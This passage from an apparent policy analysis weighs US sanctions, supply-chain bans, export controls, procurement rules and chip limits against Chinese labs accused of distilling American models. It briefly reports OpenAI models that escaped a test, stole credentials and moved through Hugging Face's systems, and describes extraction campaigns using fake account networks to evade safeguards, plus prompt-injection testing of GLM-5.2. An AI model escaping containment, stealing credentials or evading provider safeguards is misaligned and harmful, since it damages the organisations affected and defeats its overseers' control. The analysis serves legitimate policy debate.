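Sanctions would bind the Ohio company directly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency block a foreign company's property. Americans then may not deal in anything that company has an interest in. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

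If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, American customers would have to stop paying for its API, and cloud companies would have to stop sharing revenue with it. The Ohio company pays Moonshot nothing, but it uses K3 under a licence from Moonshot. It is not clear whether running a copy already on its servers would count as dealing in Moonshot's property.

Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that they would raise "hard questions" for companies in this position. It recommends wind-down periods and general licences, which are standing permissions for a whole class of transactions. The Treasury could, for example, let every American company keep using weights it had downloaded before a given date. Without such a licence, the Ohio company's lawyers might tell it to replace K3, even if a court would eventually have ruled in the company's favour.

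IEEPA also contains an exemption that might protect the download. Presidents cannot use the act to ban, "directly or indirectly", the import of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. Moonshot's published weights resemble these in some ways, since they are a finished digital work that anyone can copy.

But the Ohio company uses K3 to do work, as it would use a program, and nobody reads the weights for their content. The Treasury's sanctions regulations also tend to define the exemption narrowly, commonly excluding transactions that involve works not yet complete or the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing ones. K3 was complete when the company downloaded it, but an advance payment for Kimi K4 would be harder to defend. Fine-tuning is arguably a substantive alteration, although the company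 did it alone and gave Moonshot nothing.

In 2020, two federal courts relied partly on this exemption to block Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok. Those cases only partly help the Ohio company, because TikTok carries videos and messages, which are plainly information. Courts do not appear to have tested whether the exemption covers model weights. The exemption would be a poor defence for a company that bought continuing technical support from Moonshot, since support is a service.

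### A ban on Chinese technology in American systems

A 2019 executive order on the supply chain for information and communications technology provides the clearest power to make running K3 unlawful. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing or using technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, if the department finds an unacceptable national security risk. The department lists China as a foreign adversary.

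The department can use only part of that power. In 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already there, but said that existing customers would face no penalty for continuing to use it. A similar rule for Moonshot would stop new sales but let the Ohio company keep using its copy. Unlike antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without updates, a model that reviews contracts well in August will probably still do so in December.

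The department's 2025 rule on Chinese software in connected cars is another precedent. It exempts open-source software whose human-readable code is fully available, unless a company has modified the software for its own purposes without sharing the result. An exemption worded this way would not help the Ohio company much, because weights are not human-readable code and the company has kept its modified version private.

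The Commerce Department's blocked 2025 drafts would have used this power. The White House's proposed order on hosting Chinese models might also have covered the Ohio company, depending on how officials defined hosting. Neither measure had taken effect by October.

To impose a supply-chain ban, the department would have to show a risk, such as a hidden backdoor or Beijing's power to compel a company's cooperation. It would not have to prove distillation. A developer that had copied Claude could escape the ban if its country was not on the list of adversaries. The authority to impose a ban also rests on IEEPA, so a company challenging one could again raise the exemption for information.

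If the Ohio company had to stop using K3, it could switch to Beam, an open-weight model released in early October by Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. K3 has 2.8 trillion in total. The company would have to repeat its fine-tuning and check whether the smaller model found the same problems in its customers' contracts.

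### Export controls on American weights

A rule against publishing American weights would be a different kind of restriction. The July letter's signers opposed limits on open models in general, which would include this one. The government had announced no such rule, and existing export law would make one awkward to apply.

Export rules generally do not cover technology or software that its owner has released to the public without limits on further distribution. A developer in California can therefore post weights on Hugging Face without an export licence, even knowing that people in Shanghai will download them. This is less certain when the model's own licence restricts who may redistribute it.

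The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not for published weights. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule from May 2025, and in November 2026 it formally removed the classification, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

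Commerce can still act against individual models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline as an export licence requirement. Anthropic had not published the model's weights. If Commerce sent a similar letter to a developer about to publish its weights, the developer could hardly go ahead without risking a violation, because it cannot keep foreigners from downloading a public file.

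The developer could challenge the letter in court. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. People do not use model weights to communicate in quite the same way, so the government would have a stronger argument than it had for source code.

A letter that arrived even a day after publication would be close to useless. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

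None of this would affect the Ohio company's use of K3, a foreign model whose weights are already public. If the company published its fine-tuned version without restrictions, that version would generally fall outside the export rules too. If it kept the weights private, it would have to check the rules before sending them abroad.

### The Model Theft Act: an assessment, a list and optional sanctions

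Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the Model Theft Act in the U.S. House of Representatives in April. As introduced, it would place most of its duties on federal agencies and would not ban any model. The agencies would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out model extraction attacks, and 30 more to report to Congress. The report would have to be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex, and annual updates would follow for three years.

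The agencies would also have to identify any government bodies in China or Russia that gave attackers material assistance, estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years, and compare ways of detecting them. Public evidence on these matters is thin. Just Security expects the assessment to show how much each lab relied on distillation, although the bill requires only an account of the attackers' methods and of the economic and security consequences.

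The April text also covers resellers. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign business that knowingly supplies accounts to companies that a model's owner excludes because of their location. The bill exempts services whose sole function is to help people in China or Russia reach the internet for free expression. It would reach a company that sold batches of Claude accounts to Moonshot, but not one that sold ordinary virtual private network connections.

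The government would then publish the names of attackers on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Being listed would carry no penalty in itself, but the president could choose to block the property of attackers and resellers under IEEPA. The bill makes exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid, intelligence work and some international obligations, but not for Americans who already use an attacker's open model. The Ohio company would therefore face the same uncertainty as under any other sanctions.

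The bill's deadlines would weaken it against the campaigns that prompted it. If the president signed the April text on December 31, 2026, an assessment that used the full 180 days would end on June 29, 2027. The public list covers attacks from "the past year". Anthropic dates Moonshot's exchanges with Claude to May through July 2026, so those from May and most of June would be too old for the list.

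The bill also requires a committee vote on adding attackers to the Entity List. The vote covers attacks that happen after the assessment ends, but it must take place within 210 days of enactment. In this example, the committee would have to vote by July 29, so it would consider only about a month of conduct. This looks like a drafting mistake. Commerce could still list Moonshot for its 2026 conduct under its existing authority.

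After the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen was still calling on Congress to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Other lawmakers proposed a milder, bipartisan bill in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance against foreign distillation and would bring companies together on cyber defence, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The bill would help Anthropic protect Claude but would not affect the Ohio company.

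### Limits on what the government buys

Congress has gone furthest with federal purchasing. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act, already law, requires the Pentagon to remove certain foreign AI from its systems and stop acquiring it. It also bars contractors from using that AI, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains. The ban covers contractors' work on defence and intelligence contracts, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, so an aircraft manufacturer might still use such a model for unrelated commercial business.

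Legal summaries differ on whether section 1532 covers K3. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines "covered artificial intelligence" as the products of DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer and High Flyer's associates. The entry has a separate category for other companies that are on specified government lists or under foreign influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban that includes systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as does WilmerHale.

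On that broader interpretation, a defence contractor could not use the Ohio company's service to review a Pentagon subcontract. Even if its lawyers were unsure whether the restriction applied, the contractor would probably avoid the service rather than risk a federal contract to save money on software. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, but these would rarely cover contract review.

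Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit the purchase, deployment or use of models associated with ten named companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, it would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from restricted models through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization (storing the weights with less precision) or merging with other models.

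The Ohio company's model is a fine-tuned K3, so it is clearly a derivative. It would still be one if the company renamed or compressed it. A new American model trained mainly on K3's answers would also be a derivative, because the definition covers distillation.

That part of the definition could exclude American models that Congress would like the Pentagon to use, such as Nvidia's latest Nemotron models. Nvidia distilled Chinese models to build them, and if those models came from the ten companies and contributed substantially, the Pentagon could not buy Nemotron. This would be true even if Nvidia had used no false accounts and broken no contract, because Section 1651 restricts models based on where they came from.

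The word "substantially" would also cause disputes, for instance over whether the term covers an American model trained on documents that a small Qwen model had converted to plain text. A Pentagon buyer could not settle this by examining the weights and would have to rely on the developer's word.

As of the available public record, the two chambers had not agreed on a final bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version to the full Senate on June 15 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026), a month before K3 appeared, so the provision was probably not a reaction to that model. The House passed its $1.15 trillion version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

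In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists House texts but no compromise text. Negotiators could keep section 1651, narrow its definition of derivatives or drop it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota want to extend a purchasing ban to the whole federal government. Their China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1 as H.R. 10670, would stop agencies from using or buying AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove affected applications, and the White House budget office would have 60 days to issue rules. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

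The bill also covers software that relies on a restricted model. The Labor Department, for instance, could not buy the Ohio company's service, even though the seller is American, the servers are in Ohio and no data goes to China. The company could keep K3 for law firms and build a second version on an American model for agencies. To avoid maintaining two products, it might instead give up federal sales if they were likely to be small, or drop K3 if those sales were important.

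CTB and Zhou Zhou expect such rules to have a chilling effect beyond the government, as suppliers and regulated businesses reduce their use of Chinese models. Senator Cotton's July proposal to bar government contractors from using Chinese models would have a stronger effect if it applied to everything a contractor does. A law firm with one federal contract might then have to stop using the Ohio company's service for any client.

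### What the executive branch did

Three of the April memo's four commitments concerned information sharing, coordination among companies and better defences. Only the fourth, to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, could lead to penalties.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the memo's promises were reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese labs, and compared them with two decades of ineffective American responses to intellectual-property theft. He wanted tighter chip controls, which the memo did not mention.

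Bloomberg reported in April that AI developers were sharing little information about distillation with each other because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to Just Security. A company can safely tell a competitor that a payment card belongs to a network of fake accounts, but its lawyers may be more nervous about regular meetings where competitors discuss which customers to refuse. The Law Reform Institute, a policy organization, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity information.

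In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, mainly to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It also directs officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies on protecting American models from theft and copying. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) lists distillation among the concerns behind the memo. Like the April memo, it instructs officials and places no duty on companies that run Chinese models.

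A separate executive order encouraged American developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release. The review was voluntary, so developers of open models could skip it. The administration's broader AI framework also relied on voluntary cooperation and left out open models.

The Commerce Department's chip rule, which took effect on November 19, was the most forceful of these steps. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

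The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same rating as the H100. On 758 of these chips, the same training would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese lab could still train a model like V3 without crossing the threshold if it had all the permitted capacity to itself, but it would struggle to train anything on the scale of Kimi K3.

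An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips between buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count together. Morrison Foerster reports that operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to chips later. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies. Kratsios said Moonshot had used restricted chips in Thailand.

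The rule applies regardless of how a lab obtained its training data or whether it publishes its weights. Moonshot would face the same limits if it had never queried Claude or if it made K4 a closed model. The Ohio company needs no licence to run K3 on its own servers. The rule may affect the company only if it delays Moonshot's next model.

### How diplomacy affected the timing

Relations with Beijing explain some of the delay. Reuters' sources cited them as the reason for not listing DeepSeek and the other companies. Uren speculated on May 1 that the administration might have left chip controls out of the April memo because Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping about two weeks later.

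Diplomacy did not delay every measure, as Commerce filed its chip rule on November 16, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen at which Trump and Xi planned to meet. Morrison Foerster notes that people in Washington expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's chip policy closely, which may have made further delay politically damaging at home.

Officials may also have felt less need to act against the labs once American companies improved their own defences. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, David Sacks said publicly that such defences could reduce the case for immediate government intervention, although he was not stating official policy. If the defences failed, officials could still list or sanction the labs without a vote in Congress.

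## Whether copying justifies restricting open models

Proof that Moonshot had copied Claude would be a reason to penalize Moonshot. Someone who wants to restrict open models because of copying has to establish more than that. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Chinese labs obtained American capabilities improperly.
2. Those capabilities matter a great deal to the labs' models.
3. Publishing the weights multiplies the harm, because it undercuts the companies that paid for the research and spreads the capabilities without safeguards.
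4. Restricting the models would reduce that harm.
5. No narrower measure would do as well at a lower cost.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, comes closest to making the whole case for restricting open models because of copying. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he called distillation theft and said American companies could not justify spending billions on models that competitors copy for free. He wants the Commerce Department to cut Chinese models off from American businesses and clouds. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that labs which extract capabilities and then publish the results are subsidizing the world's AI users at American developers' expense. FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorses the Model Theft Act in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model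 Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and adds that distillation lets Chinese labs get around chip controls.

Even these advocates don't argue that copying alone justifies a ban. FDD Action and the *Just Security* article call for punishing the companies that do the copying. McGuire supports a ban, but mainly because of the security risks of Chinese software, and he would not restrict American open models.

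The public evidence supports the first premise for several labs, though not for every company that Washington has named. It supports only a weaker version of the second, in which distillation is a substantial shortcut but probably not the main cause of Chinese progress. Even if the first two premises were certain, the other three would still need support.

### What publishing the weights adds

A Chinese lab that kept a distilled model closed would be one more competitor. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host the model too, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

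Dean Ball's worry about investment depends on this effect. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open models will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. But both claims can be true, because a lead can be valuable and still end before the company recovers its investment. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on a model and earns $1 billion a month from it, after running costs, until an open model matches it. The company makes a $1 billion profit if its lead lasts seven months, but loses $2 billion if it lasts four.

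Those are realistic lengths. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The commercial harm from copying therefore depends on how many months distillation takes off the lead, and no public evidence establishes that number.

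Truth on the Market argues that the complaint works better as a dumping complaint, in which a state-backed competitor sells below cost and damages a domestic industry. Proving dumping would require evidence of underpricing and injury, and so far the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek loses money overall despite its profitable API, and K3 was barely cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI still led the business market in July, which doesn't look like serious injury, although both might have charged more without Chinese competition.

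American customers gain much of what American companies lose to Chinese open models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) attributes the models' appeal to their offering roughly 90% of an American model's capabilities for less money. American developers benefit too. Asia Times (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab largely modelled the architecture of its Inkling model on DeepSeek-V3 and used synthetic data from Kimi K2.5 to start its post-training. If Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs, its open release passed some of Claude's abilities to another American company, though this doesn't help Anthropic.

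The Jamestown Foundation documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The *Just Security* article on imposing costs cites these contracts and argues that capabilities extracted from American models will probably reach the Chinese military and intelligence services in the same way. That is a serious reason to stop extraction, but publishing the models adds little to the danger because, as Dario Amodei argued in his July statement for Anthropic, China could use a model without publishing it.

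Publication matters more for criminals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a joint test by the British and American governments. On a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models did so six and seven times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks.

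The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are on for the public. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that blocks the request. This supports the claim that publishing a model can spread dangerous capabilities, but it has little to do with copying. K3 would be just as useful to the criminal if Moonshot had written every training example itself, and so would an equally capable American open model.

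Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders examine it without the developer's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It did not have to trust that Z.ai's API gave inspectors the same model it gave customers. The two governments tested Moonshot's K3 before its weights were public, and they ran only a selective set of evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

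### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The best-known case of an open model helping a defender is Hugging Face's response to an attack in July. OpenAI's models had entered through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face's security team first sent the logs to frontier models behind commercial APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers to reconstruct the timeline and find out which credentials the attackers had touched. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the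 company's systems.

Hugging Face says that its existing monitoring detected the attack and that it used GLM-5.2 afterwards for the analysis. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) give the model too much credit by reporting that the company used it to detect the attack.

The incident is good evidence that a defender may need a capable model it can run itself, but weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese. Hugging Face describes trying closed models first, not American open ones, which might also have worked. The company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

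One incident also cannot establish that open models help defenders more than attackers. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, and it refused none of them. Hugging Face needed a model that would do such work, and an attacker would want one too. The attacking models in this case were closed and had escaped from a test, so a ban on Chinese or open models would not have prevented the attack. But it might have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to respond.

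### What a ban would change

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, and Fedasiuk points out that open weights "cannot be unreleased". McGuire tries to allow for this in his proposal. He would prohibit American businesses from using Chinese AI companies' APIs, stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, and forbid anyone in the world from running those models on American AI chips. Individuals who downloaded a model would face no penalty.

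The chip rule is the only one of these measures that would bind users abroad, and K3's size gives it some force. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, while an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 10 chips

Most people who want to run K3 therefore have to rent chips, and McGuire says almost all suitable ones come from American companies. Large foreign cloud companies might obey the rule to protect their future supply of chips. But the Commerce Department would struggle to find out what a company in Jakarta was running on ten chips it already owned.

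The rule would do even less about small models. Alibaba's Qwen models account for most Chinese downloads, and many fit on a laptop. QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026), a repost from *Foreign Affairs*, cites Stanford researchers who found that local models could accurately answer 71% of queries in 2025, up from 23% in 2023.

A ban would therefore do little to stop criminals, who are the least likely to comply. The Chinese military would not have to comply either, except where it depended on foreign clouds or on chips that the United States could withhold.

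The ban would most clearly affect sales inside the United States. Some American companies would replace Kimi or Qwen with a closed American model, and the extra revenue would help its developer pay for research. The companies that switched would pass part of the cost on to their customers. Abroad, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face the same Chinese competitors.

It is unclear how much losing American customers would hurt those competitors. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If other customers were still waiting, they could have replaced many departing American subscribers. Losing American cloud hosts would probably be worse, because they would pay Moonshot to offer K3 on their own chips, letting it earn money from customers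 it lacks the capacity to serve itself.

Other Chinese labs depend less on selling to Americans. DeepSeek's losses exceeded its revenue in the first seven months of 2026, so something other than sales was already paying for much of its work. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, even though the company was on the Entity List for almost all of that year. This is only weak evidence of how a ban would affect the company, because the listing did not stop Americans from buying its services.

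A ban on all Chinese models would also be a poor way to discourage copying, because a lab would lose its American customers even if it stopped using false accounts or had never used them. Some labs might stop publishing their weights if they had done so mainly to gain American users. They could still distill Claude, but American researchers could no longer examine the resulting models. Limiting American open models would make even less sense as a response, because it would punish developers whom nobody had accused of copying.

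### Punishing fraud instead of distillation

Fedasiuk would make the penalty depend on what a lab did. He would sanction labs that use networks of fake accounts and evasion software to extract a competitor's outputs, and treat labs that train on the open internet or distil open models as fair competitors. The Atlantic Council has published a similar argument, using the phrase "conduct, not code". Unlike a ban based on nationality, this approach gives a lab a reason to stop using fake accounts and evasion software.

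Fedasiuk would first have CAISI or another independent body learn to verify extraction campaigns, because the evidence so far has come from the accusers' own investigations. Labs it caught would then face sanctions. He would also have the Federal Trade Commission require AI services to disclose which base model they use and where they process data. He wants the government to support American open models with computing time and advance purchases.

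The best objection is that extraction will continue through middlemen. *Lawfare* describes the campaigns as an offshoot of a grey market that sells American AI services to customers in mainland China, and expects that market to be hard to dismantle. Sanctioned companies can also change their names. The *Just Security* article on imposing costs cites a finding by the risk intelligence company Kharon that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

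Fedasiuk concedes that a determined lab could get round the penalties. He would put the middlemen on the Entity List too, leaving the labs with slower, smaller and more expensive channels. That would be worthwhile because the benefit of distillation depends partly on volume. His approach is also better than a ban on this point, because a ban would leave the false accounts and resellers in place.

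A harder problem is that sanctions for fraud can also restrict the use of models. Fedasiuk notes that some of the available penalties could cut labs off from Western business customers, and these would hurt an American company that relied on K3, whatever their purpose. General licences for copies already downloaded could reduce that damage. The government could also stage the penalties, as the *Just Security* article proposes, starting with the Entity List and keeping full blocking sanctions for labs that don't change their conduct. The article says China might retaliate by restricting critical minerals, and a general ban would carry the same risk.

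Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) objects to using national security powers for what it regards as a private complaint. It recommends that the American companies go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude imports that infringe trade secrets. The accused would get a hearing there, but the commission might not be able to block downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that its power over imported "articles" does not extend to digital files sent electronically.

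### Company defences

Another option is to leave most of the work to the companies. Fedasiuk thinks they are mainly responsible, and that companies wanting Washington to treat their outputs as strategic assets should secure them accordingly, by checking customers and improving detection.

In June, *Just Security* argued for imposing penalties and dismissed private defences as triage, because the labs replaced banned accounts within hours and faced no penalty. That was fair for the first half of the year, but the autumn safeguards, which Anthropic says sharply reduced what distillers could harvest, have weakened the objection. These defences target the extraction itself without restricting American users of open models, a considerable advantage over a ban.

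These measures don't punish anyone, and they inconvenience some honest customers. Moonshot reportedly responded to them by turning to Google and Meta, a switch that shared standards would make harder. Sanctions would remain useful against a lab that kept trying, but the case for restricting a lab's models weakens as the lab gets less from the teacher model.

### Garry Tan's American distillation regime

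Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, says the government should not protect closed models from distillation. "I would do nothing," he told CNBC, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He would let smaller American labs train open models on Claude or GPT outputs obtained through ordinary paid access, but he does not defend the use of stolen credentials.

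Tan thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers do with the answers they buy. He also objects that these companies trained on other people's work without asking. Fedasiuk replies to the second point that Anthropic faced an American court over pirated books and paid $1.5 billion, whereas no court will make Moonshot pay. That is a good argument for Chinese labs' victims, but it doesn't count against Tan's proposal, because American start-ups can be sued in the same courts as Anthropic.

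His plan would also let Thinking Machines learn from Claude as freely as it learned from Kimi. If American labs could learn from the best American models, businesses might need Kimi less. Y Combinator would profit because it invests in the kind of company the plan would help.

But Moonshot could download an American open model trained on Claude too, and so learn from Claude indirectly without opening false accounts. Tan's plan might therefore lawfully shorten the closed companies' lead by more than covert distillation does now. He accepts that frontier companies need to keep a price premium and calls the balance "a tightrope".

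A waiting period could make the balance easier to strike. If American labs could distil a closed model only six months after its release, the company in the earlier example would already have recovered its $6 billion. A fee for training use would also pay for the research. Either would need enforcement against labs that started early, so Tan's regime would require some action.

### The security case against Chinese models

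McGuire's main reason for a ban does not depend on whether Chinese labs copied Claude. He fears that Chinese models will write insecure code for American businesses, and he points out that Washington already bars Chinese cars and routers on security grounds. Others worry about censorship and about relying on suppliers that Beijing can control, and these risks don't depend on copying either.

Government tests partly support the concern about safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. But results vary between Chinese developers. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, which hide instructions in material such as emails, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber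 requests. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones.

Censorship is well documented too. The same *Just Security* article reports that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, including denials of the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when they run on a customer's own servers, and that CAISI found the tendency growing with each new model. This matters a great deal for a search engine or a history lesson, but less for software that sorts invoices.

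Censorship may also affect code. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive (a rate of 20%, for example, could rise to 30%). DeepSeek may not have intended this, since training a model to avoid certain subjects might disturb its other behaviour, but customers would still get the insecure code.

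In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Jensen Huang responds to concerns about backdoors by saying that companies are free to customize and isolate open models. Isolation protects their data, but it doesn't correct the code a model writes. McGuire argues that a company could customize a model to try to train out bad behaviour but could not tell from the weights whether it had succeeded. He is right about the limits of inspection, but they apply to American models too. A company can also review and test the code a model writes, as it should with code from any source.

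Published weights reduce the danger of dependence but do not remove it. If Beijing stopped Moonshot from releasing new models, American users of K3 would have to find a successor elsewhere. Cloud companies are more exposed because K3's licence requires model-hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering the model commercially.

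These risks justify stricter rules where a failure would be most serious, such as in defence systems and power grids, but they don't yet justify treating every use alike. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* supports eventual limits but predicts that a rushed ban would fail, partly because it would look arbitrary without published evidence. It proposes first giving CAISI about $60 million a year to test models regularly. It also argues that labels for Chinese models are meaningless without such tests, which is a fair criticism of Fedasiuk's disclosure rule.

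*Regulate, Don't Ban* would also make access to the American market depend on testing, but every country's models would face the same tests, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would also test for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. A Chinese model that passed every safety test but denied the Tiananmen massacre could therefore enter the market under *Regulate, Don't Ban* but fail under *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.
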